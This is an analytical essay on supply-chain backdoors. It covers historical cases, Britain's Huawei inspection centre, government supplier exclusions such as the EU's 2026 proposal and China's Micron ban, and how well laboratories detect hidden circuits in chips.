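| Crypto AG | Secretly owned supplier | Journalists | Leaked histories | 50 years |
| Dual EC | Published standard | Microsoft researchers, then journalists | Mathematical analysis showed the possibility; leaked memos pointed to intent | 1 year for the possibility, 7 for intent |
| Intercepted shipments | Tampering in transit | Journalists | Leaked NSA documents | At least 4 years |
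| Juniper | Intruder in the source code | Juniper | Internal code review | Over 3 years |
| SolarWinds | Signed software update | FireEye, a customer | Investigation of its own break-in | 9 months |
| XZ Utils | Trusted maintainer | Andres Freund, a user | Investigation of slow logins | 5 weeks |
| Pagers and walkie-talkies | Front companies | Hezbollah | The devices exploded | About 7 months for the pagers, 9 years for the walkie-talkies |

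No buyer in these cases found the backdoor by testing the product before using it. Hezbollah's scanners did not detect the explosives, and the laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS did not notice that a safeguard did not work. Crypto AG's own engineers, who had the designs, did better.

Technical investigation succeeded several times, usually faster than leaks did. The successful investigators mostly had access that the buyer of a foreign chip lacks. Juniper could read its own source code, Shumow and Ferguson had a published design, and Freund could read the code of XZ Utils, which is public. FireEye had to take apart a finished product without the source code, but it knew to look because intruders had already stolen from it. Luck also mattered, because Freund would have had no delay to investigate if the XZ backdoor had run a little faster.

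The table omits backdoors that nobody has found, and it may understate how well testing works. A government that catches a backdoor before buying may reject the product quietly, and good inspectors may deter suppliers from trying. The table also doesn't show which states plant backdoors most often. American operations are prominent in it partly because Snowden and whoever leaked the CIA's history exposed American secrets, while outsiders have seen much less of the Chinese and Russian services' files.

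A long record of trouble-free use is also weak evidence that a product has no backdoor. Five of the seven rows include an operation that went on for more than three years before the public or its target learned of it, and the equipment worked normally for most of that time.

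## How Britain examined Huawei's equipment

Britain had access to Huawei's products that buyers of foreign chips usually lack. For more than a decade, inspectors at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, read the Chinese company's source code and attacked its equipment on copies of British telecoms networks. The annual reports on their work are probably the fullest public record of a government using inspection to decide how far to trust a foreign supplier.

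Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later signed contracts with most of BT's rivals. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on how to manage the risk. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November.

### The centre in Banbury

Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). Staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

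In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for an urgent review of the centre's effectiveness, and the review led to the creation of the Oversight Board in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, a GCHQ official, chaired the board and continued to chair it as head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which took over GCHQ's role in dealing with Huawei. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, network operators and Huawei. All the members, including Huawei's own executives, agreed to even the harshest reports.

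Each year the centre, the operators and GCHQ chose which products to examine. They ranked equipment by the damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach it, according to the board's *Annual Report 2016*. Huawei then supplied the hardware and the code. In a product evaluation, inspectors tested one product on its own, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they imitated an operator's network, where possible with its real settings, and looked for ways to break in. They reported their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time.

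The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing or choice of work. They repeatedly found no major concerns. They did not judge the technical work, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed.

The centre still depended on the cooperation of its owner, Huawei. In 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that inspectors requested, and it was slow to renew the letter giving the managing director authority over money and staff. The board's *Annual Report 2021* also records that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. The board judged that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, but a less willing supplier could have used the same powers to obstruct it far more.

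### Matching the code to the product

Before network equipment can run a program, software tools must translate the program's source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a processor can execute. Engineers call this process a build. Inspectors who have read the source code therefore need binary equivalence, which is proof that the binary on the device came from that code.

To get this proof, the centre had to build the product in Banbury from the source code it held, compare the result with the binary Huawei had released, and account for any differences. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning the same code and tools give an equivalent result each time. Otherwise, a mismatch might come from a hidden addition or from untidy engineering, and the code that inspectors read may not be the code running in the network. An independent rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds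 backdoor, which the attackers added during the build.

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011. The attempt failed because, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and had delivered it by the end of 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the centre had been inspecting incomplete code for about its first seven years. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but a supplier that wanted to hide something could have put it in the missing code.

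With the full code, the centre found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its products. The board's *Annual Report 2018* describes a trial with four products, only one of which the engineers had made repeatable. No operator could use that version, because it depended on other software that did not match what British networks ran.

The board's *Annual Report 2019* describes several faults in Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools were long out of date and could produce different results from the same input. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents.

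By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, and Huawei had promised binary equivalence for all the network products it officially released in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for one customer rather than a normal result of its engineering. The centre also had to analyse each of the five versions of the same 5G base station that Britain's four operators were using in 2019.

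The Oversight Board stressed that binary equivalence shows only that inspectors are looking at the right code, not that the code is well made or secure.

### The verdicts from 2015 to 2021

Each report in the table covers the calendar year before it.

| Report | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
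| 2018 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance, with "serious and systematic defects" |
| 2020 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 5 | Progress on single issues, but no overall improvement in quality |

In its 2017 report, the board also found the risks sufficiently mitigated. These early verdicts look generous now, since the inspectors did not have all the code and could not match the code they had to the equipment in use, two problems the board knew about by 2017.

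In 2018 it changed its verdict to limited assurance. Besides the failed builds, the NCSC had found that many products relied on another company's operating system that would lose normal support in 2020, often years before the products themselves did. The system also had an old design, in which a flaw in any program could give an attacker control of all the others.

The 2019 report contains the most detailed evidence. Inspectors compared an older version of the software for a 4G base station with a newer one that was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. A programmer who fixes a flaw in one copy can easily miss the others. The newer version had only six copies, but it still appeared to include code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

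Huawei's own rules required programmers to replace certain risky functions with safer ones. The inspectors found lines that gave a risky function the name of a safe one, so the code appeared to follow the rules but still used the risky function. The Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, which the board described as a proposed budget for activities not yet specified.

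The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and some especially badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. Such counts depend on the inspectors' skill and effort as well as the product's quality, so they are a poor basis for comparing suppliers.

In 2019 the centre also found a vulnerability of national significance. The NCSC delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could first protect its networks. This is good evidence of the centre's independence, because its staff worked for a Huawei company but kept the flaw from Huawei's headquarters.

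The 2020 report also describes critical flaws in fixed-line broadband equipment that forced operators to take extraordinary action. Huawei repaired the flaws, but its repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. The NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws in Britain.

The assessment was more positive in 2021. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported during 2020, and three-quarters of the circuit boards with the ageing operating system had been updated or replaced, or had reached the end of their supported life. But new inspections kept finding the same kinds of problems. The NCSC expected to offer better assurance in future, mainly because a new telecoms security law would raise standards for all suppliers.

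### Why ordinary flaws defeat assurance

In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed poor basic engineering. That judgement is about the defects as a group and does not rule out that someone planted one of them.

If a product has several hundred flaws, inspectors have little chance of picking out a deniable backdoor, one that looks like an ordinary bug. A risky function with a safe function's name would be alarming in well-written code, but it did not stand out in Huawei's because the bad habit behind it was common there.

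Poor record-keeping removes the other source of evidence, the history of a change, which is what raised suspicion about the Linux change of 2003. The NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace every binary back to its source code and to the people who wrote it, but Huawei could not do this reliably. An investigator who found a suspicious line might have had no way to learn who added it, when or why.

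A hostile state may not need to plant anything in a product that already has many exploitable flaws. Suppose one product has 300 such flaws and another has 10, and inspectors find 90% of them in each. They miss 30 flaws in the first product and one in the second. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws in Huawei's equipment. A state with influence over the supplier would have an advantage over other attackers, since it might see the source code and the list of unfixed flaws.

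Finding hundreds of ordinary flaws should therefore hardly change p, the probability of a backdoor, because a careless supplier would produce them whether or not it was honest. It does show that d, the chance of detecting a planted flaw and recognising it as planted, is low. The reports gave a government no reason to drop strong suspicions of Huawei, and no proof that it was wrong to have only weak ones.

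### What the centre achieved and what it could not do

The centre gave British operators detailed knowledge of the weaknesses in their networks and got many of them repaired. The NCSC argued that finding so many problems showed the system was working. It said even limited assurance was possible only because the centre had made the defects fairly well understood, so that in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix them.

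This work required rare skills, and recruitment was slow. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers, and at the end of 2020 it had 39 staff. Britain needed this arrangement for a single supplier, and a country without an agency like GCHQ would struggle to copy it.

The inspectors could not make Huawei improve its engineering. The NCSC first demanded proper control of versions and build tools in 2010, and was still complaining about both ten years later. Huawei's teams also worked in such different ways that the inspectors could learn little about new products from the ones they already knew.

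American sanctions made inspection harder still. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, the company began replacing American components, and the centre found that it would have to put much more effort into examining hardware, which laboratories find difficult even with a single chip. The restrictions also applied to the centre and delayed its purchases of testing tools until Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020. The NCSC considered the centre fundamental to managing the risk from Huawei, but after the United States tightened the rules in 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records that the government later ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

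Li and Soo's *Huawei challenges competitors to subject themselves to same regulatory scrutiny* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, defended the company as the only major network supplier that let a British watchdog test its source code, and urged competitors to do the same. He had a point, because the board published no equivalent inspection of Huawei's rivals. It measured Huawei against good industry practice, so readers cannot tell how much better the others were. Juniper's experience suggests that a close look at a western supplier can also find serious problems, but the lack of a comparison does not make Huawei's equipment any safer.

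The public can no longer follow the work. The government has not published an annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The responsible department has since replaced the committee with internal oversight, as TelcoTitans reported in *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

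Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, also tried to win trust by letting outsiders inspect its code. In 2018 it opened a transparency centre in Zurich, the first of several, where governments and business customers could examine its source code, updates and rules for detecting malicious programs. They visited premises that Kaspersky ran, whereas the Banbury centre had permanent staff with a duty to GCHQ.

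Antivirus software is also harder to vouch for, because it needs access to almost every file on a computer and receives new instructions from its maker many times a day. A visitor can examine today's version thoroughly and still learn little about what the company will send next month.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products on 20 June 2024. New sales agreements became illegal a month later (Thompson Hine, *BIS Prohibition on Kaspersky Products*, 2024). At the end of September, Kaspersky also had to stop sending American customers updates, without which antivirus software soon loses most of its value.

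In its *Final Determination*, the bureau had to decide whether the rules covered Kaspersky's transactions and whether those transactions posed an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. Neither test required it to find a backdoor. Its main concern was that the Russian government could compel the company to hand over data or misuse its access to customers' computers. Kaspersky objected that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns instead of an evaluation of its products, and said it had offered to have a trusted third party verify them. Verification might have settled suspicions about what the software already contained, but the Russian government would still have had power over the company.

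## Why governments exclude suppliers without proof of a backdoor

The American ban on Kaspersky followed reasoning that several governments had already applied to Huawei. Inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. A later update could add one to a clean product, and the supplier's home government may be able to order such an update. A buyer could not replace the equipment in time if this happened during a crisis, so it should keep the supplier out of important systems from the start. A high-risk supplier is one that a government restricts because of who can control it, regardless of what tests of its products find.

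### The premises and the objections to them

British inspectors had Huawei's source code and could still give only limited assurance, which supports the claim that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. Huawei answers that no government has published proof of a backdoor in its equipment. In February 2020, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through the interfaces that police use for wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

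A better objection is that inspection cannot clear other suppliers either, so its limits are a reason to worry about all of them and cannot by themselves justify excluding one. Huawei's main western rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, also sell complicated products with bugs, and both have manufactured in China. Excluding Huawei also makes operators more dependent on those two. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2 for about a day.

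The premise about updates holds for almost all modern equipment, but the buyer has some defences. An operator can test an update on a copy of its network, install it in stages and close the supplier's remote access. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a plan to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act, includes similar measures, such as dividing networks into separate segments and having outside auditors check the testing of hardware and software. But an operator that delays an update to test it also delays the security fixes it contains, and SolarWinds' customers installed a signed update that looked normal. A supplier that knows of an unfixed flaw in its own product may also be able to exploit it without sending an update.

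The most disputed premise is that a government can compel a supplier to help it spy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei submitted a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law does not let the authorities order equipment makers to plant backdoors. The company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse such an order, and Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes matters little if a company cannot resist the government in an independent court.

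The United States, like China, can compel its companies to cooperate. American law can require communications providers to hand over foreigners' messages, and in July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transferring data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate legal remedy there. Defenders of exclusion can point to a real difference, which is that American companies sometimes fight back in public, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a phone. But a company under a secret order may not be able to tell anyone about it, and a company can't resist if the government never asks it, as when the NSA got its backdoor into Cisco's routers.

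The last premise is that replacing equipment takes too long, and the deadlines governments set support this. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. But slow removal might only justify limiting each supplier's share of a network, so that the rest keeps working if one supplier turns hostile. Another objection is that a company that sabotaged one customer would probably lose all the others, which gives it a strong commercial reason not to. This is fairly convincing in peacetime, but in a war the decision would belong to the company's government, which might care very little about lost sales.

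This argument depends mostly on the premise about compulsion, because the other three apply to any foreign supplier and most domestic ones. That premise is a judgement about a country's laws and politics, which engineers are no better placed to make than anyone else.

### From argument to law in 5G networks

Governments first acted on this reasoning at scale when preparing for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In August 2018 Australia told its operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used suppliers likely to be subject to extrajudicial orders from a foreign government. The announcement did not name any companies, but Huawei said the government had told it that neither Huawei nor ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, could supply 5G equipment.

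Australia also had a technical reason. In older networks, operators could keep a distrusted supplier out of the core, which handles the most sensitive functions, and let it supply the radio equipment at the edge. Australia's signals intelligence agency believed that this separation would break down in 5G as sensitive functions moved outwards. Simeon Gilding, who had led the agency's intelligence and offensive cyber operations, wrote in 2020 that his team had tried to design protections against a state with power over the supplier. They considered what they could do with such power themselves and found no protections that would stop them.

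In January 2020 the British government barred high-risk suppliers such as Huawei from the core of 5G networks but let them provide up to 35% of the equipment in the rest. It reversed that decision in July. Nobody had found a backdoor in the meantime, but new American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply had undermined the centre's ability to vouch for future products. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The minister, Oliver Dowden, said that the year's decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

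The United States first restricted government purchasing. A defence law passed in August 2018 barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and, from 2020, from dealing with contractors that used it. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the American constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, treating the law as a decision about how the government spends its money. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, stopped approving new equipment from the two companies, even for sale to private buyers.

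Replacing the old equipment cost far more than Congress expected. It set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to reimburse smaller operators, many of them in rural areas where Huawei had been the cheapest choice. By 2022 the regulator estimated that the claims it had approved would cost $4.98 billion. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, and until then some operators were left running equipment that the government had called a threat.

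In January 2020 the EU published a voluntary "toolbox" of 5G security measures, which encouraged governments to judge each supplier's exposure to interference from a non-EU state and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, told Fortune (2020) that the EU was equipping its members to build infrastructure "with the highest security standards".

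Members used these tools very unevenly. Sweden barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020 and required operators to remove existing equipment by January 2025. Germany, the largest market, reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024, giving them until the end of 2026 to remove the two companies' equipment from the core network and until the end of 2029 to replace the software that manages the radio network. In June 2023, the Commission found that only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude any supplier. Sweden later cited this fragmentation as a reason for binding European rules, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

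### The Commission's plan for binding rules

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the toolbox with law. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and telecoms. The proposal classes hidden backdoors as "non-technical" risks, along with dependence on a single supplier and kill switches that could disable electricity grids. Backdoors are made of code or circuits, but the classification fits the Commission's view that supply-chain security is no longer only a technical matter.

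As proposed, the process would start with a country. If a risk assessment or another source, such as a member state's public statement, suggested that a country posed a serious and structural risk, the Commission would examine several things:

- whether the country's laws or practices make companies report security flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them
- whether independent courts and democratic controls can correct abuses
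- whether there is substantiated information about cyberattacks by groups the country controls, and whether it is unable or unwilling to help stop them
- what EU risk assessments, member states or international organisations have reported about it

Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days, so the ministry may know about a flaw before most users do. This rule would worry a buyer even if the supplier were completely honest.

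Once the Commission had designated a country, a supplier would be high-risk if it was established there or controlled by that state, its companies or its citizens. Control means decisive influence, whether direct or through other companies. The Commission would map the suppliers in a market, investigate their ownership, hear their objections and publish a list. If a supplier did not answer questions about its owners in time, the Commission could assume that it was controlled from a designated country. Crypto AG's hidden ownership shows why the Commission might want that power.

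Some consequences would follow without any further decision. High-risk suppliers could not help write European cybersecurity standards, hold European security certificates, receive EU funding for components in key systems, or bid for public contracts to supply such components. Excluding them from standards work makes particular sense after Dual EC. Telecoms operators would have to remove these suppliers' components from the key parts of mobile networks within 36 months of the list's publication. An operator that broke the ban could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

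A supplier could apply for an exemption, but it would have to give clear evidence that its safeguards ensure "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference" by the designated country. Clean inspection reports could not prove this, because they describe only the product and the exemption depends on a government's future conduct. A supplier might come closer by giving up all remote access or moving its ownership and management out of that country.

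The Commission estimated that the removal would cost mobile operators €3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for five years. The chief executives of 17 operators warned that it could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and the operators benefit from cheap equipment, but the Commission's own estimate also shows that the removal would be expensive.

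### Why member states resisted

Most governments supported the general aim but did not want the Commission to make such decisions for them. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (May 2026) records that they wanted clearer methods for identifying suppliers and key systems. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. The Commission had based it on the EU's power to regulate the single market, but national security remains each member state's responsibility.

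An Estonian case strengthened their position. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* explains that Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave an opinion in Elisa Eesti that the EU has no power to determine how member states should protect their security. The opinion, which does not bind the court, is awkward for both sides of the argument about Huawei because it limits what the EU can impose but leaves national governments free to exclude suppliers themselves.

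At a ministers' debate in June, Spain and Estonia wanted member states to help define the risks, and Finland welcomed the freedom to go further than the European rules. *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) reported that by July many governments were asking for more say over emergency measures and over which suppliers and countries are listed. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that they later proposed making the 36-month deadline flexible, so that it could depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives.

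China had been applying pressure from the start. In January, its foreign ministry said the EU plan had no factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, and promised measures to protect Chinese companies (MLex, *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers*, 2026). At the World Trade Organization in June, China called the non-technical criteria arbitrary and discriminatory, according to the state-owned newspaper Global Times (*China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026).

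At the end of November 2026, EU member states reportedly gave up the power to designate countries such as China because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Politico for this, adds that regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment, so Huawei remains exposed to restrictions. The revision is not yet law, and the European Parliament, which has an equal say, could try to restore the power. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the Parliament, has already criticised the retreat.

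Under the original plan, most suppliers would have become high-risk through their link to a designated country, and the Commission would have had to prove only that link. The proposal also had a route for banning a single company that posed a significant risk to at least three member states. If the final law relies on something like that route, the Commission will probably have to explain what is dangerous about each company, which takes longer and gives the company more to contest in court.

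### Whether the EU rules would reach AI chips

The January text could apply to AI data centres, but it would not restrict their chips straight away. It covers data centre and cloud providers, among other businesses, and mentions cloud computing and semiconductors as supply chains where dependence on high-risk suppliers may be a problem. However, its detailed list of key systems is for telecoms networks. To ban an AI chip from data centres, the Commission would first need a risk assessment of that supply chain. It would then have to classify the chips as key components and adopt a separate ban, after considering the economic effects.

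A shortage of alternatives would count on both sides of that decision. Dependence on a few suppliers is one reason to treat a component as key, and AI chips clearly qualify. But the Commission must also consider whether buyers could get the component elsewhere, and buyers of leading AI chips mostly could not.

Europe's AI data centres rely mainly on American chips, so the rules would be hardest to apply to the United States, an ally. The criteria in the January text did not exempt allies, and one could argue that they covered the NSA's interception of routers. But the member states that would not name China seem very unlikely to name the United States. To address dependence on America, the Commission instead plans a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to move highly critical public-sector work to computing services based in the EU, though those services could still run on NVIDIA's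 chips.

### Micron and China's preference for domestic technology

China applies much the same reasoning to American suppliers. On 31 March 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. On 21 May the regulator said that Micron's products had relatively serious security problems and posed a major risk to the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products.

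Unlike Australia's government, the Chinese regulator said it had found a problem in the supplier's products, but it did not say what the problem was, so outsiders could not check the claim. Memory chips are also a surprising first target, because they mainly store data and offer less opportunity to misuse it than processors or network equipment. Micron's South Korean competitors could supply similar chips, and China's own manufacturers were catching up, so China could ban Micron's products with little disruption.

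The timing made many people suspect retaliation. Less than six months before the review began, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the verdict came on the last day of a G7 summit that criticised Chinese economic coercion. The security concern could also have been real, because a government in Beijing that had read Snowden's documents would have had good reason to distrust American hardware. Micron estimated that it stood to lose a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company would stop selling server chips to data centres in China.

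The Chinese government has also been replacing foreign technology without accusing specific suppliers. According to the Wall Street Journal, a confidential 2022 order known as Document 79 required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. In December 2023 the authorities published a list of 18 processors they considered safe and reliable for government computers, all of them Chinese designs and some from Huawei. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. China had by then also questioned NVIDIA about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, but a rule that favours domestic suppliers applies whether or not the chip has a backdoor.

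### Telling security from protectionism

Excluding a supplier can protect a buyer even when inspection would miss a backdoor, as it did for the Soviet Union and China with Crypto AG. It can also protect against orders the supplier's government might later give it, which no inspection could find. Several governments have since used the same reasoning to restrict the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

The decision then depends on estimates that nobody can verify. Suppose a hostile shutdown of Europe's mobile networks would cost €500 billion, and that removing high-risk suppliers would eliminate the danger. The Commission puts the cost of removal at €17 to 21.5 billion, so removal is worth the money if the chance of a shutdown is above about 4%. Two officials who put the chance at 10% and 1% should therefore reach opposite decisions. Including the harm from espionage would lower the 4% threshold,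 and including retaliation would raise it. No laboratory result would settle the disagreement, so governments can easily use the method for other purposes.

A government that wants to help its own manufacturers can give the same reasons for excluding a foreign supplier as one that fears sabotage, and it may well have both motives. In May 2019 President Trump called Huawei very dangerous, and in the same remarks said that it might be part of a trade deal with China. It is hard to see how a trade concession would have reduced the danger. A spokesman for China's business lobby raised the same suspicion about Europe, saying that the EU's measures went beyond what security required, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

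Some signs help to distinguish a security motive from other motives. A security rule should be strictest where the damage would be worst, as Britain's was when it kept Huawei out of the network core. A government's security claim is also more believable when the rule badly hurts its own interests than when it benefits from the rule. By that standard, Australia's decision looks more like a security measure than the Micron ban does, since Australia had no large network manufacturer to protect and China was its biggest trading partner. Published criteria help too, because outsiders can at least check whether a government applies them to suppliers from friendly countries.

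Trade concerns can also discourage governments from excluding suppliers. EU governments reportedly dropped the country list because they feared China would retaliate against their exports, not because they had learned anything reassuring about Chinese equipment. A supplier's absence from a future European list may therefore reflect its home country's economic power as much as the safety of its products.

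## How well laboratories can find hidden circuits in chips

Governments that exclude suppliers without proof argue that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. Researchers have tested this claim on chips by hiding small changes and counting how many their colleagues found. These inspectors did well, but they could compare the chips with the designer's plans, and the areas they examined were tiny compared with an AI processor.

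### Tests that leave the chip intact

In a functional test, engineers feed a chip chosen inputs and check its outputs against the specification. This is cheap and needs no second chip, but engineers can't try every possible input. Checking every pair of 32-bit numbers a simple adder might receive would take 585 years at a billion tests per second. Engineers therefore choose inputs that are good at revealing manufacturing defects. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) that these inputs may be worse at revealing Trojans. A chip containing a Trojan will pass if the Trojan stays inactive throughout the test.

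Engineers can also measure how much power a chip draws, how long its signals take or what radiation it gives off. Extra circuits can change these measurements even while inactive. Engineers usually compare the chip with a golden reference, a chip known to be clean. Dubrova and colleagues estimate that such measurements typically miss anything smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. NVIDIA's H200 has about 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, so by that estimate a Trojan of several million transistors could escape notice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also warn in *TroLLoc* that normal manufacturing variation between chips makes small differences harder to see in advanced chips.

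A buyer that distrusts the foundry also cannot get a golden reference, because the same foundry made every chip of that design. Inspectors can instead group the chips in a batch by their measurements and look for outliers. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) notes that this fails if every chip in the batch has the Trojan.

Ashok, Turner and colleagues tried this kind of sorting in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), using a diamond sensor that maps the magnetic field above a working chip. Their software separated clean circuits from altered ones without being told which was which, as long as the Trojan's trigger made up at least 0.5% of the circuit. They used programmable chips, which a user can rewire with software, as stand-ins for chips altered in a factory, and they opened the chips' packages to get the sensor close enough.

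Laser imaging can find much smaller changes. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can scan the transistors through the back of the chip. Krachenfels and colleagues varied the supply voltage during the scan, and the reflected light showed which transistors were on. On programmable chips with 28 and 20 nanometre features, they could detect a change to a single logic gate without damaging the chip. For comparison, they needed an earlier scan of the same design, made when they knew the design was clean. A buyer could use the method to check whether anyone had tampered with such a chip since the earlier scan, but not whether the chip was already compromised at that point.

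X-rays can in principle show a whole chip in fine detail without damaging it, but Dorschel and colleagues write that this has so far required a particle accelerator as the X-ray source. Most laboratories that want to see individual circuits therefore destroy the chip.

| Method | What inspectors compare the chip with | Destroys the chip? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | The specification | No | Circuits that act only in rare conditions |
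| Power, timing and radiation | Usually a golden reference chip | No | Small Trojans |
| Laser imaging | Usually a scan of a clean chip | No | Details too fine for light to resolve |
| Electron microscope | The designer's layout, or a clean chip | Yes | Circuits that look alike but work differently |

### The test on four chips

The fullest public test of using an electron microscope to find hidden circuits is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means smaller features.

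Designers assemble most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library for the foundry's manufacturing process. They put filler cells, which do no computing, in the gaps between standard cells. Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the design files. Since nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, Moos instead altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

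He made ten changes to each file, at random positions. In four places he replaced a logic cell with filler, so that the chip would appear to contain a circuit added to the design in the file. In the other six he replaced a logic cell with a different one of the same size. Across all the files, he changed 40 of 3.4 million cells.

His colleagues did not know where the changes were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took several thousand microscope images of the lowest layer, and lined them up with the design file. Their software then looked for signs of logic where the file showed filler, and compared each logic cell with another that had the same label.

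| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They also had 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which a person could check in a day or two. Some came from dirt, since a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nanometre chip.

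The overall result of 37 out of 40 is a poor estimate of the chance of finding a Trojan in a modern chip, because all three misses were swapped cells on the most advanced chip. The inspectors caught only three of the six swaps on that chip, so the true detection rate for swaps there could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

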